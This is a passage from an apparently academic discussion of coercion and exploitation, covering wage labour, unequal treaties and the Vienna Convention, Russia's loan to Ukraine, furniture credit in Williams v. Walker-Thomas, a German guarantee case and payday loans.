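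Both states still let an employer recover tuition for a qualification that is useful elsewhere, provided that the worker didn't have to get it to take the job, the employer asks for no more than it spent, and the amount falls as she serves out the agreed period. If the nurse's $10,000 had paid for such a qualification, she would owe $2,500 after eighteen months of a two-year term. She would owe nothing under either law if the hospital dismissed her for a reason other than misconduct. These conditions partly distinguish the price of something the worker received from a penalty for leaving. California's ban also covers "quit fees", the cost of hiring a replacement and lost profits, none of which pays for anything she can take with her.

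The penalty here is a debt rather than the prison sentence used in peonage, and the employer created it through a contract that the worker may have signed when she had other jobs to choose from. On Hughes's reasoning, such a contract would not usually amount to servitude, but the ILO definition refers to *any* penalty. A $2,500 charge may be a nuisance to a nurse with savings, while a much larger one could keep an immigrant nurse at a hospital she is desperate to leave. The amount matters because the employer has made it a penalty for leaving.

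### When the only alternative is destitution

A garment worker in a sweatshop may be able to quit on any payday without owing anything. If she quits, she loses her wage and has only what she would have had without the job. Her employer may not have threatened her or caused her poverty, and she may be better off with the job than without it, which is the point the nonworseness defence of sweatshops relies on. But if her only alternative is to go hungry, it is not obvious that she works voluntarily.

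Karl Marx thought that wage labour in general was coercive. In *Capital* (1867), he described workers as free in two senses: nobody owns them, and they have no land or machinery with which to support themselves. They can refuse any particular employer but have to work for someone. Marx argued that they spend part of the day producing the equivalent of their wages and the rest working unpaid for the employer's profit. In his view, their lack of property explains both why they accept this arrangement and how employers can exploit them without physical force.

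Nozick disagreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and who rank the opposite sex in the same order. The top-ranked man and woman marry each other, then the next two, and so on. The last man and woman can marry each other or nobody. Each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five, but those people had a right to marry whom they chose, so Nozick says that the last couple also marry voluntarily. He says the same of a worker who must take a bad job or starve, provided that nature, or people acting within their rights, limited her options.

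The analogy clearly shows that other people can narrow our options without wronging us, but it is less successful in showing that we then choose voluntarily. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that, on such a view, a rightfully imprisoned murderer isn't forced to stay in prison. We can think that his guards have every right to lock the door and still deny that he stays voluntarily.

In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Serena Olsaretti separates voluntariness from rights. On her view, a person acts non-voluntarily if she acts *because* she has no acceptable alternative. She describes a woman who is free to leave a city in the middle of a desert but stays, non-voluntarily, because she would die on the way. Another woman is confined to her city by an electric fence but stays voluntarily, because she loves the city and has no wish to leave. A garment worker who enjoys her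 job and would keep it even with better options could likewise be working voluntarily, whereas one who keeps it only to avoid hunger is not.

Olsaretti's account of the worker's choice is more plausible, but it leaves open whether her employer has wronged her. If another factory offered her an excellent wage and she accepted only because she would otherwise starve, that choice would also be non-voluntary, yet few people would blame the second employer. The account is more damaging to a general defence of markets that justifies low wages because workers chose them.

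Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), puts more weight on what the employer did. On his view, an offer is coercive if the worker would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting position and the employer is preventing him from having it. In his example, someone kidnaps a worker, abandons him on an island and then offers him a badly paid job in a factory there. The kidnapper's offer is coercive, but if another factory owner on the island who had no part in the kidnapping offers the same job, that owner may exploit the worker but does not coerce him.

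The three accounts diverge if we vary how the garment worker lost the farm that used to support her. However she lost it, she takes the job only because she would otherwise go hungry.

| How she lost the farm | Nozick | Olsaretti | Zimmerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drought ruined it | Voluntary | Non-voluntary | Not coercive |
| The factory owner lawfully bought the land and evicted her | Voluntary | Non-voluntary | Coercive |
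| The factory owner's men drove her off illegally | Non-voluntary | Non-voluntary | Coercive |

Zimmerman's verdict on the second case is attractive because the factory owner made her need the job he now offers, but it depends on what counts as preventing someone from having an alternative. A baker who locks his shop at night keeps hungry people from free bread, a feasible alternative that they would strongly prefer, yet it would be odd to say that he coerces them when he sells it in the morning. To exclude the baker, Zimmerman seems to need a view about which alternatives people ought to have, which would bring back the moral baseline.

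Cohen's own account is about workers as a group. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), he imagines ten people locked in a room with a key that will let only one of them out. Each is free to leave as long as nobody else takes the key, but they aren't free to leave together. Similarly, a worker with no savings might manage to open a small shop, as some immigrants to Britain had done, but there aren't enough such openings for all workers. Cohen concludes that workers can be individually free to stop working for employers but collectively unfree to do so.

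The idea of collective unfreedom answers people who point to the garment worker who saved up and opened a stall. Her success does not show that everyone on her production line could have done the same. Collective unfreedom isn't always a grievance, since a theatre audience is collectively unfree to sit in the front row. It is more serious when people are competing to escape hunger or an abusive factory. But showing that workers are collectively unfree doesn't show who, if anyone, is coercing them, and an employer who raised wages would not create more ways out.

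### How outside options affect the use of force

Economists have studied when employers find it profitable to use force. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky model an employer who offers a contract to a worker with no money. The employer can pay her if the work succeeds and punish her if it fails. Before making the offer, he can also spend money on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusal worse for her, such as guards or the power to bring back runaways. She accepts if

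expected pay − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ outside option − force

The right-hand side is her disagreement point. The employer lowers it by force, as the boat owner did by threatening the fisher's garden.

An invented example shows what happens when her outside option improves. Success is worth 72 to the employer. The worker can raise the probability of success, *a*, by working harder, at a cost to her of 100*a*². Force of *g* costs the employer *g*²/140. His most profitable contracts are then:

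| Outside option | Force | Chance of success | Pay for success | Punishment for failure | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 30% | 30 | 30 | −21 |
| 18 | 14 | 20% | 40 | 0 | 4 |

With a better outside option, the worker faces less force and no punishment. Force saves the employer money by letting him pay less for success, and he pays only when the work succeeds. When her outside option improves, he has to pay more for each success, so he settles for less effort. Success becomes less likely, and he gains less from coercing her. One more unit of force saves him 0.3 on average when her outside option is worse and 0.2 when it is better. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that coercion makes people work harder but always reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker.

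The model helps explain why, after the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, serfdom declined in the west but landlords in the east later tightened it. In the model, scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more profitable, but it can also give workers better alternatives, which makes coercion less profitable. Coercion increases if the effect on prices is larger. Scarce workers therefore gain little if landlords or the law can stop them from reaching other employers.

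In this model, the worker's decision depends only on her outside option minus the force her employer uses. In the second row of the table that difference is 4, because the employer has taken 14 from an outside option of 18. A worker whose outside option was 4 to begin with, and whose employer used no force, would accept the same contract. If the law disarmed the first employer, his worker would get at least 18. Disarming employers would not help the other worker, because hers uses no force, and she would need higher pay or a better outside option. This difference counts against a single scale of coercion, which the model seems to favour because it treats force as a continuous quantity and ordinary employment as the case where force is zero.

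## Unequal treaties: agreements between states under force and economic pressure

States have also used force to worsen each other's outside options, and until the twentieth century the treaties they obtained this way were valid. The Opium War of 1839–42 began after a Chinese official, Lin Zexu, seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that British merchants were smuggling into China. By August 1842, British forces had blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and stationed warships off Nanjing. The emperor's envoys signed the Treaty of Nanjing aboard one of these warships.

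China ceded Hong Kong to Britain and opened five ports to British merchants: Guangzhou, Xiamen, Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai. It also agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars, made up of 6 million for the destroyed opium, 3 million for debts Chinese merchants owed to British merchants, and 12 million for what Britain had spent on the war.

In return, China got an end to the fighting. British forces would leave Nanjing and the canal once the emperor had approved the treaty and paid the first instalment, but they would hold two islands until China had paid in full and opened the ports. Some Chinese merchants may have gained from the new trade, though the government could have opened the ports without a war. Like Henry, who paid to keep his affair secret, China was better off paying than refusing but worse off than if the other party had left it alone.

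Further agreements in 1843 put British subjects in China under British law and promised Britain any privilege that China later gave to another country. *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (Ding, 2026) explains that such "most-favoured-nation" clauses locked weaker states into permanent concessions and spread each concession to all the Western powers. The United States got a similar treaty in 1844 without having fought China.

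### Why a treaty signed at gunpoint was valid

Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, explains that before the First World War coercion did not affect a treaty's validity, because states could lawfully go to war to pursue their interests. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, writing in 1625, thought a ruler might not be able to keep the gains of an unjust war with a clear conscience, but still considered the treaty binding. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui argued on practical grounds that the losing side needed to be able to bind itself. If a victor couldn't rely on its enemy to keep the peace terms, it would have no reason to stop fighting before it had destroyed the enemy completely.

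On Hobbes's view of extorted promises, the treaty between Britain and China was also valid, because the two states had no common sovereign to forbid such promises. But if that is why it was valid, such treaties should stop being valid once states accept a law against war.

The label "unequal treaty" became a political slogan much later. In 1924 the Chinese Nationalist Party, led by Sun Yat-sen, demanded the abolition of all unequal treaties. It objected to terms such as those providing for foreign concessions, foreign courts and foreign control of customs. Ding uses the label for treaties that Britain forced on China, but also finds a "strikingly unequal character" in recent trade agreements because so many of their clauses begin "Cambodia shall" or "Malaysia shall".

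A treaty's terms don't always show whether a state was forced to accept them. A strong state could force a weak one into a treaty that puts identical duties on both, and a small state might willingly accept one-sided terms in return for protection. When lawyers eventually wrote a rule against coerced treaties, they based it on the pressure used rather than the terms.

### The Vienna Convention

The change began with the Pact of Paris in 1928, in which states renounced war as a means of settling disputes. Sixty-two countries eventually ratified it. When Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931, the United States refused to recognise any change in legal rights brought about by breaking the pact, and the League of Nations told its members to do the same. In the Munich Agreement of 1938, Germany, with British and French approval, made Czechoslovakia give up the Sudetenland under threat of invasion. Rasmussen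 thinks the agreement discredited the old belief that a coerced treaty at least gave the weaker state a way to avoid bloodshed.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, has separate rules for coercing a diplomat and coercing a state. According to the commentary *Article 51 Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a state's consent has no legal effect under Article 51 if it was obtained through acts or threats against the state's representative. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the articles, explained in 1966 that this would include threatening to ruin a negotiator's career by exposing a private indiscretion. Threatening to bankrupt the negotiator's country, however, usually doesn't invalidate a treaty.

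Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was "procured" by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter, which means the unlawful force must have caused the state to agree. So a state that is defending itself, or acting with the Security Council's authority, may be able to impose binding terms. Article 75 confirms that an aggressor can be bound by obligations that result from lawful measures against it. A defeated aggressor and a defeated victim of aggression might be equally frightened and have equally few alternatives, but only the victim could escape its treaty. This fits Wertheimer's account, in which coercion requires a wrongful proposal, better than Feinberg's, in which only the amount of pressure matters.

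The drafters disagreed about whether such treaties should be *void* or merely *voidable*. A voidable agreement, such as a contract made under duress, stands unless the victim cancels it, while a void one never has legal effect, even if the victim says it is content. Two of the Commission's experts wanted to let the coerced state decide, but the Commission followed an earlier expert, Hersch Lauterpacht, and treated coerced treaties as a matter for all states. A frightened government might not dare to complain, and other countries also have an interest in making conquest unprofitable.

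### Why the convention left out economic pressure

Nineteen states proposed an amendment to add economic and political pressure to Article 52. Countries from the Soviet bloc and the developing world supported it, while most industrialised democracies opposed it. The sponsors withdrew the amendment, and the UN Conference on the Law of Treaties adopted a compromise, the *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*. In it, states condemned the use of any such pressure to obtain a treaty in violation of sovereign equality and freedom of consent. The vote was 102 to 0 with four abstentions, according to Just Security's *Negotiations at Gunpoint* (2025). But the declaration isn't binding, and most commentators read "force" in Article 52 as armed force only.

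The case for the amendment starts from consent. If a country sells nearly everything it produces to one buyer, that buyer may be able to dictate terms without military force. Lauterpacht thought the distinction between physical force and other coercion was flexible, and mentioned starving a country into submission by cutting off its imports.

The case against invalidating treaties over economic pressure is that states always use their strengths in negotiations. A large country that says "lower your tariffs or we will keep ours" is putting economic pressure on a small one, and so is a lender that attaches conditions to a loan. If such pressure were enough to invalidate a treaty, few agreements between unequal states would be safe. Weaker states could suffer too, since others would have less reason to make concessions to a government that could later disown its side of the bargain.

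Just Security describes a middle position, on which economic pressure counts as force only when it is exceptionally grave and its results are comparable to those of a military attack. This treats economic and military pressure as differing in degree. Ordinary trade negotiations would not count as force, but somebody would have to decide how much economic hardship is equivalent to an invasion.

### Would peace treaties still be possible?

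Burlamaqui's worry applies to Article 52, even for armed force. A victim of aggression may want to give up a province to stop the killing, and the aggressor may refuse to stop if the cession will be void. The rule then seems to forbid a deal that both sides prefer to continued fighting, which is the same problem that the nonworseness argument raises about costly rescues.

Rasmussen replies that the rule should be judged by the wars it prevents as well as by those it prolongs. An aggressor that can't get lasting legal title to conquered land has less reason to attack. Suppose that without the rule there would be ten wars, and each victim would end its war by giving up a province, losing 40 in total. With the rule, no such treaty is possible, and each victim fights on and loses 70. The victims' combined losses would be 400 without the rule. With it, they would be 420 if there were six wars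 and 350 if there were five, so the rule would have to prevent at least five of the ten wars to reduce those losses.

These invented figures are based on the assumption that the only alternative to a binding cession is a longer war. Rasmussen points out that states can also agree to a ceasefire that leaves the legal status of the territory open, as India and Pakistan have done over Kashmir. If that reduced the harm to 50, preventing three of the ten wars would be enough. Security Council approval could also make some agreements valid, although lawyers dispute whether approval given afterwards can do so.

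Rasmussen argues that conquest has been rare since 1945 and that concessions often invite further demands. He cites the Minsk Agreements of 2014 and 2015, which provided for more autonomy in parts of eastern Ukraine but didn't prevent Russia's full invasion in 2022. This evidence is at most suggestive, because nuclear weapons and alliances may have done more than treaty law to deter conquest, and one failed settlement doesn't show that the next would fail. His argument also requires the people under attack to bear the burden of protecting others from future wars. That may be justified, but it shows that Article 52 is meant to do more than protect the coerced state's consent.

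### Russia's $3 billion loan to Ukraine

The same dispute about force and economic pressure reached the English courts through a loan. In December 2013 Ukraine issued $3 billion of bonds, paying 5% interest a year and due in December 2015, and Russia bought them all. According to Pinsent Masons' *Ukraine granted permission to defend itself in UK trial*, the loan was the first part of a $15 billion support package that Vladimir Putin had agreed with Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych. Ukraine had just decided not to sign an association agreement with the European Union. Protests followed, Yanukovych fled in February 2014, and Russia soon seized Crimea.

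Ukraine made three interest payments totalling $223.33 million but did not repay the principal. The Law Debenture Trust Corporation, an English company, sued as trustee for the bonds. It told City A.M. that Russia had directed it to sue (*Russia takes its war with Ukraine to London’s High Court*). English law governed the contracts.

The Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Statement Relating to Supreme Court Hearing* (2021) says that Russia's economic and military aggression left Ukraine with no choice but to borrow. Ukraine alleged that Russia had restricted trade, threatened further restrictions, and threatened Ukraine's territory and independence. It objected to this pressure, not to the 5% interest rate. It also argued that its government lacked the legal power to borrow the money, that its finance minister lacked authority to sign, and that withholding payment was a lawful *countermeasure*,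 a step that international law allows a state to take in response to another's breach.

The trial judge ordered Ukraine to pay without a full trial. The Court of Appeal decided that the duress defence needed one, and in March 2023 the Supreme Court agreed, but only for part of it. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023) gives these results:

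| Ukraine's defence | Majority | Lord Carnwath |
|---|---|---|
| No legal power to borrow | Rejected | Rejected |
| No authority to sign | Rejected | Rejected |
| Duress by threats of force | Trial | Trial |
| Duress by economic pressure | Rejected as a separate defence | Trial, together with the threats of force |
| Countermeasures | Rejected | Trial |

English courts have developed the test of illegitimate pressure mostly in commercial disputes, including one between an airline and a travel agent. The majority held that Russia's alleged threats of force could meet this test. Carrying them out would almost inevitably have involved violence against Ukrainian soldiers and civilians and damage to property, and threats to do these things are standard examples of duress when a private person makes them. The judges saw no reason to treat a state differently. A court could also decide whether the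 pressure was illegitimate without ruling on whether Russia had broken international law.

They treated trade restrictions differently because embargoes, sanctions and protectionism are normal parts of statecraft, and some sanctions are admirable. Even if Russia had broken trade treaties, that would not have settled the question, which was whether the pressure was illegitimate under English law.

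Lord Carnwath disagreed on both points. He thought it unnecessary to separate the economic threats from the physical ones, because Ukraine alleged that they were parts of a single plan. He also couldn't see why a court judging one state's conduct towards another should ignore international law.

Carnwath is more persuasive on normal statecraft. War was a normal part of statecraft in 1842, but that didn't make the threat to Nanjing any less coercive. Some economic pressure is legitimate, such as the sanctions that many countries imposed on Russia after 2022, but that doesn't make all of it legitimate, just as the right to self-defence doesn't make all force legitimate. The majority's stronger reason is that judges in London would have to decide which trade restrictions are acceptable between foreign governments, and English courts usually avoid disputes of that kind.

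If Ukraine proves that the threats of force were made, the trustee will have to prove that they did not contribute to Ukraine's decision to borrow. Ukraine won't have to show that it would have refused the loan without them. The judges also said that the economic pressure could strengthen Ukraine's case if it made the threats of force more effective. Under this ruling, an embargo can add to the effect of a threat of invasion, but it cannot be duress by itself, however severe it is.

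Debevoise, in *Supreme Court Allows Ukraine to Defend Claim Under Eurobonds* (2023), describes this as apparently the first case on duress against a state by sanctions or threats of force. The March 2023 ruling, which sent the case to the High Court, appears to be the latest in the dispute. It did not decide whether Russia made the threats or whether they influenced Ukraine. Even if Ukraine wins, it might not be able to keep the $3 billion, because a borrower who cancels a loan would normally have to return what it borrowed.

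### Agreements under threat of tariffs or lost aid

More recent disputes concern economic pressure from the United States. In October 2025 Donald Trump announced trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia. According to Ding, the United States would spare a country's exports from its trade restrictions if that country imposed US-aligned tariffs on Chinese exports. Cambodia also promised not to challenge certain American tax measures at the World Trade Organization (WTO), while the United States made almost no matching promise. The Malaysian agreement puts the corresponding restriction on both countries.

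Whether sparing someone from tariffs is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. An analysis published by WITA, the Washington International Trade Association, describes a similar deal with the European Union as "the result of economic coercion". The agreed tariff was still higher than the one that applied before January 2025. Europe gained relative to the tariffs that the United States had threatened, but relative to the earlier ones it made concessions only to limit its losses.

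WTO commitments could supply a moral baseline here. A country that has promised to keep its tariffs below a certain level makes a threat when it says it will break that promise unless it gets something new. Whether American tariffs broke such promises depends partly on the exceptions the treaties allow. Even if they did, Article 52 as most lawyers read it wouldn't help Cambodia, because breaking a trade agreement isn't armed force.

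Ding therefore considers other ways to challenge these agreements, such as asking the International Court of Justice for a non-binding advisory opinion. The more promising route is to ask whether a WTO member can sign away its right to bring disputes. Other members also benefit from that right, since rulings clarify everyone's obligations and discourage unilateral retaliation. This argument does not require showing coercion, but a small country that brought the case could face more of the pressure that led it to sign.

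The United States put economic pressure on Ukraine to sign a minerals agreement while Ukraine was at war with Russia. In February 2025 American officials demanded half of Ukraine's rare earth minerals, ostensibly as payment for past aid. A later draft would have given the United States the whole interest in a fund that Ukraine would pay into until it reached $500 billion. Volodymyr Zelenskyy refused both. In early March the United States stopped military aid and intelligence sharing. TRT World Research Centre's *Coercion and Consequences* attributes Ukraine's return to the negotiations and its eventual signature to the threat of losing that aid.

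Before the signing, Just Security gave two arguments that such a treaty could be void. The first is that withdrawing promised help from a country fighting for its survival may be grave enough to count as force. The second is that, even if only armed force counts, Article 52 doesn't specify who must use it. If Russia's unlawful invasion put Ukraine in a position where it had to sign, perhaps the invasion "procured" the treaty, even though the United States got the minerals.

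The second argument resembles Steiner's theory of exploitation, which holds that a tug master can exploit a ship whose cable someone else cut. The argument would also have called into question the American treaty with China in 1844. But as an account of coercion it is too broad. If a neighbour had sold Ukraine weapons at a fair price, Ukraine would also have needed that contract only because of the invasion, yet nobody would want it to be void. The minerals deal looks wrong because the United States used Ukraine's danger to demand more, which is a complaint about exploitation. If the United States had already promised the aid, threatening to withhold it could also be coercive, but because of the promise rather than the invasion.

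### Armed force and closed alternatives

Suppose a country imports most of its grain. A neighbour could send warships to turn back every grain ship, or it could refuse to sell the country grain. A blockade is a use of force, so a treaty obtained by an unlawful blockade would be void, while a treaty obtained by refusing to trade would normally be valid. People might go equally hungry either way, but the blockade stops the country from buying from other willing sellers and the refusal does not. Anderson's account of coercion depends on this kind of power to close off what someone else can do, and merely refusing to sell isn't an exercise of that power, however much hunger it causes.

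There is a moral difference in kind close to the legal line, but not exactly at it. A state at the centre of the world's financial system could threaten to cut off any bank or shipping company that serves another country. This would keep willing sellers away without using military force. Ding describes such control over "chokepoints" as a source of coercive power, yet under the usual reading of Article 52 it is only economic pressure. Conversely, a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat to occupy an uninhabited rock would be void, even though losing the rock might barely affect the threatened state.

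The usual defence of the legal line is that force is easier to identify than unfair economic pressure. It is, but Article 52 also requires someone to decide whether the force was unlawful, and states rarely admit to aggression. In *Bombs for Bargains*, Najandimanesh (2026) asks whether a treaty imposed on Iran under sustained military pressure could be valid, and the answer depends on whether that force violated the Charter. Still, a rule covering all economic pressure would raise an equally difficult question about almost every trade negotiation. The present rule also suited the industrialised democracies that opposed a wider one, since they could apply the most economic pressure.

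A narrower extension would follow the moral difference more closely. It could cover economic threats to break an existing obligation or to stop third parties from dealing with the target, but not a simple refusal to trade. A large country could then still demand major concessions in return for access to its market, but not for access it had already promised.

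## Debt-based terms: furniture credit, payday loans and Haiti's indemnity

A lender who turns a customer away doesn't stop her from borrowing elsewhere, so offering a harsh loan usually looks more like refusing to trade than imposing a blockade. But a loan lasts for months or years, and its terms can make the borrower more dependent on the lender than she was at the start.

Between 1957 and 1962 Ora Lee Williams, who was raising seven children in Washington, D.C., signed fourteen credit contracts with the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company. She paid in monthly instalments, and the store kept ownership of the goods until she had finished paying. In April 1962 she bought a stereo for $514.95. She soon fell behind, and the store went to court to take back everything she had bought since December 1957. *Some Economic Insights into Application of Payments Doctrine* (Bowers, 2014) reproduces the list,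 which includes a wallet, potholders, sheets, a mattress and a washing machine.

The store relied on a clause that divided each payment among all her purchases in proportion to what she still owed on each. Every balance therefore shrank at the same rate, and none reached zero until all of them did. She owed $164 on her older purchases just before she bought the stereo. Leaving aside any further charges, this is what she would still have owed on them as she made more payments:

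| Paid after buying the stereo | Owed on older goods if the oldest debts are paid first | Owed on older goods under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $164 | $164 |
| $164 | $0 | $124 |
| $400 | $0 | $67 |
| $600 | $0 | $19 |

Bowers puts her purchases over the five years at about $1,500 and her payments at $1,056. That leaves about $444, less than the price of the stereo. If the store had applied her payments to the oldest debts first, she would have owned everything except the stereo.

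A local appeal court condemned the store, which had noted her $218 monthly government stipend on the back of the stereo contract, but thought it had no power to help her. Judge Wright (1965), in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co*, held for a federal appeal court that judges could refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. His test has two parts:

- **No meaningful choice.** A gross inequality of bargaining power can remove a party's choice, and so can fine print or deceptive sales practices that keep her from understanding the terms.
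- **Unreasonably favourable terms.** The court considers whether the terms unreasonably favour the other party, given the circumstances and business practices when the parties made the contract.

Wright sent the case back because the trial court had made no findings about whether the contracts were unconscionable. *Unconscionability's Greatly Exaggerated Death* (Russell, 2019) incorrectly describes the court as invalidating the clause. After the ruling, the District of Columbia banned such clauses by statute.

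The test resembles Valdman's theory of exploitation, which also combines an excessive benefit with a victim who can't reasonably refuse. But Wright was concerned about ignorance as well as need. He thought someone with little bargaining power who signs an unreasonable contract without knowing its terms has probably not consented to all of them. Judge Danaher, dissenting, thought Williams knew "precisely where she stood". If so, her complaint would have to be that she lacked alternatives and the store took advantage of that.

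### The case for the clause

The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended this kind of clause in *Unconscionability: A Critical Reappraisal* (1975). Furniture loses value once used, often faster than the buyer pays for it. If Williams owed $444 on a stereo that would fetch only $200 second-hand, and the store could take back nothing else, it would lose $244. The store could protect itself with a larger deposit or a higher price, but a poor customer might prefer to pledge goods she already has. Epstein thought courts should protect people from fraud, duress and their own incapacity, and otherwise leave such terms alone.

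Bowers adds that Williams started with small purchases, and the store trusted her with a washing machine and a stereo only after she had paid reliably. Lending to her was also expensive, because the store sent agents to customers' homes on the day their relief cheques arrived to cash them and keep the instalment. He thinks the clause let her buy new things without first paying off the old ones, and that she would probably have been worse off without it. By default, the common law lets a creditor choose which debt to reduce if the debtor doesn't say, so the store could have applied her money to the potholders and kept its claim on the washing machine.

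Bowers also argues, less convincingly, that the real reason the store could take everything was that each new contract gave her more time to pay for her earlier purchases. More time to pay for a mattress didn't undo the payments she had already made on it, and by the time she defaulted she had paid more than the older goods cost.

A better reply to Epstein is that used sheets and curtains are worth almost nothing to a store, but a family that loses them has to buy new ones. If a mattress would sell for $5 but cost $60 to replace, taking it would recover only $5 of the store's losses, while the fear of losing it would give Williams a reason to pay up to $60 to keep it. Epstein could accept this and say that the fear makes the loan possible, because customers who have more to lose default less often. That is a reasonable defence if customers who default could have paid. But if Williams had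 run out of money, taking her mattress would hurt her far more than it helped the store.

Epstein's defence also assumes that customers understand the clause and can shop elsewhere. Williams testified that she thought an item became hers once she had paid enough to cover it. A store has little reason to offer a lower price in return for a clause that its customers don't understand.

### The daughter who guaranteed DM 100,000

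Unlike Williams, who got a stereo, a German woman received nothing for taking on a much larger debt. In 1982 her father, an estate agent, asked a savings bank to raise his credit limit from DM 50,000 to DM 100,000, and the bank wanted her to guarantee the debt. She was 21, had no savings and took home about DM 1,150 a month from a fish factory. In the case materials collected by Babusiaux (2019) in *Comparative Private Law*, a bank employee tells her that she isn't "entering into any big obligation" and that he needs her signature for his records.

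Four years later the father's business failed and the bank claimed the full DM 100,000 from her. By January 1992 the debt had grown to about DM 160,000, increasing by roughly DM 12,000 a year. When she signed, creditors could have taken DM 413.70 of her monthly income, or about DM 5,000 a year, so the debt would have grown even if she had paid that much every month.

She was weak because she was inexperienced and didn't want to let her father down. Her disagreement point alone would suggest that she was in a strong position, since she had not been short of money, refusing would have cost her nothing financially, and her father and the bank both wanted something from her. Lloyds Bank v Bundy, in which Denning wrote about inequality of bargaining power, also involved a family guarantee, by a father for his son's company.

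Such guarantees were common. Becker cites the German banks' association as saying that borrowers' spouses guaranteed about 35 to 40% of business start-up loans. According to Babusiaux's materials, the banks often didn't check whether relatives could pay. They wanted to stop borrowers from moving assets to their families and to make borrowers more careful. Here too, much of the security's value came from the pressure it created. A father may take fewer risks if failure would ruin his daughter, even if she could never repay the bank.

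The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest court for civil cases, at first ruled for the bank, reasoning that any adult knows a guarantee is risky. The German Federal Constitutional Court (1993) overturned that ruling. It held that civil courts must review a contract that puts an unusually heavy burden on one side and results from structurally unequal bargaining. As in Wright's test, both the terms and the weaker party's bargaining position matter.

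When the case returned, the judges declared the guarantee void. The Bundesgerichtshof's *BGH NJW 1994, 1341* (1994) explains why the size of the debt alone was not enough to void it. Guarantees are one-sided by nature, and freedom of contract includes the freedom to take on a debt one will probably be unable to pay. A guarantee far beyond the guarantor's means is void only if it also involves something the creditor is responsible for, such as exploiting the guarantor's inexperience or emotional ties.

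The court found several such circumstances. Parents and adult children owe each other consideration under German law, and the father had breached that duty by asking his daughter to risk her future for his business. The bank had requested her guarantee and couldn't seriously have believed that she could pay. Its employee had also played down the risk and hadn't mentioned that the form covered a building loan of about DM 2.5 million as well as the credit line.

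These reasons involve misplaced trust and misleading statements more than poverty. A rich daughter who signed for the same reasons would have some of the same complaints, though she could have afforded the loss. A poor daughter who understood the form and had a share in the business might have had none.

### The arithmetic of a payday loan

A payday loan is a small loan due for repayment from the borrower's next wage. A typical American price is $15 per $100 for two weeks, which is an annual rate of 390% (26 two-week periods × 15%). A borrower who takes $300 owes $345 two weeks later, but if she was $300 short this month, she may not be able to spare that much from her next wage. Where the law allows it, she can pay the $45 fee and *roll over* the loan, which postpones the $300 for another two weeks. The annual rate is therefore relevant to her, though it may seem irrelevant to someone who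 repays after two weeks and never borrows again.

| Rollovers | Weeks until she repays | Total fees | Total paid on a $300 loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $45 | $345 |
| 3 | 8 | $180 | $480 |
| 6 | 14 | $315 | $615 |
| 25 | 52 | $1,170 | $1,470 |

After fourteen weeks, she has paid more in fees than she borrowed and still owes the original $300. Loans secured on a borrower's car can work similarly. Credit Slips' *Arbitration Unconscionability Post-Concepcion* (2012) describes a Missouri case in which $1,000 of payments on a $2,200 loan reduced the balance by six cents.

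The debt is so hard to escape partly because paying the fee to roll over the loan doesn't reduce the amount owed. Suppose the lender charged the same 15% a fortnight but also collected $50 of the loan each time. The borrower would clear the debt in twelve weeks and pay $157.50 in fees. If she rolled the loan over for twelve weeks instead, she would pay $270 in fees and still owe the $300.

The repayment schedule also changes her bargaining position. When she first borrowed, she was $300 short. When she asks for a rollover, she owes $345 to a lender who may hold a cheque from her or have access to her bank account. If they can't agree, the lender can collect at once, which may leave her without money for rent. The lender didn't cause the original shortage, but the first loan created part of the pressure to take the next.

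Even so, the fee may not be exploitative on every theory. Suppose staff and premises cost the lender $20 per loan, and defaults by one borrower in fifteen add another $20. A $45 fee is then close to what a competitive market would charge, and Wertheimer would have little reason to call it exploitative. Sample could still object that the lender makes money from an unmet need. One could also still object to the rollovers, because competition can bring the price down to cost without making the loan easier to repay.

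### Do payday loans make people worse off?

Adair Morse, in *Payday Lenders: Heroes or Villains?* (2011), used natural disasters in California to test the effects of payday lending, because disasters create a sudden need for cash that has nothing to do with how well people manage money. She compared similar communities with and without payday lenders, and found that a disaster led to about 4.5 extra foreclosures per 1,000 homes in the following year. Where there were payday lenders, the increase was smaller by 1.0 to 1.3 foreclosures per 1,000 homes.

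Brian Melzer reached the opposite conclusion in *The Real Costs of Credit Access* (2011). In states that banned payday loans, he compared households near the border of a state that allowed them with households farther away. Access to the loans made families with incomes between $15,000 and $50,000 about 25% more likely to have difficulty paying the mortgage, rent or utility bills.

These findings are compatible. A loan may save the home of someone who needs money once, after a flood, but harm someone whose wages fall short every month, because the fees add to the next month's shortfall. Neither study followed individual borrowers, so we don't know from them how many people are in each position.

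The lenders would be easier to condemn if borrowers didn't realise how long they would stay in debt. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott et al., 2022) tested this with a large payday lender by asking borrowers how likely they were to borrow again and comparing their answers with what happened. The least experienced quarter were too optimistic about avoiding another loan, but the rest were right on average. Experts surveyed for the study had expected borrowers to be much more optimistic than they were.

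Borrowers also valued a reward for staying out of debt unusually highly, which suggests that they wanted help resisting the next loan. In the researchers' model, banning payday loans leaves borrowers worse off, but limiting repeat borrowing may help them. These findings count against the view that every payday loan results from ignorance. They also suggest that rollovers do more harm than the first loan, although a borrower can foresee a rollover and still have no good way to avoid it.

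### What price caps do

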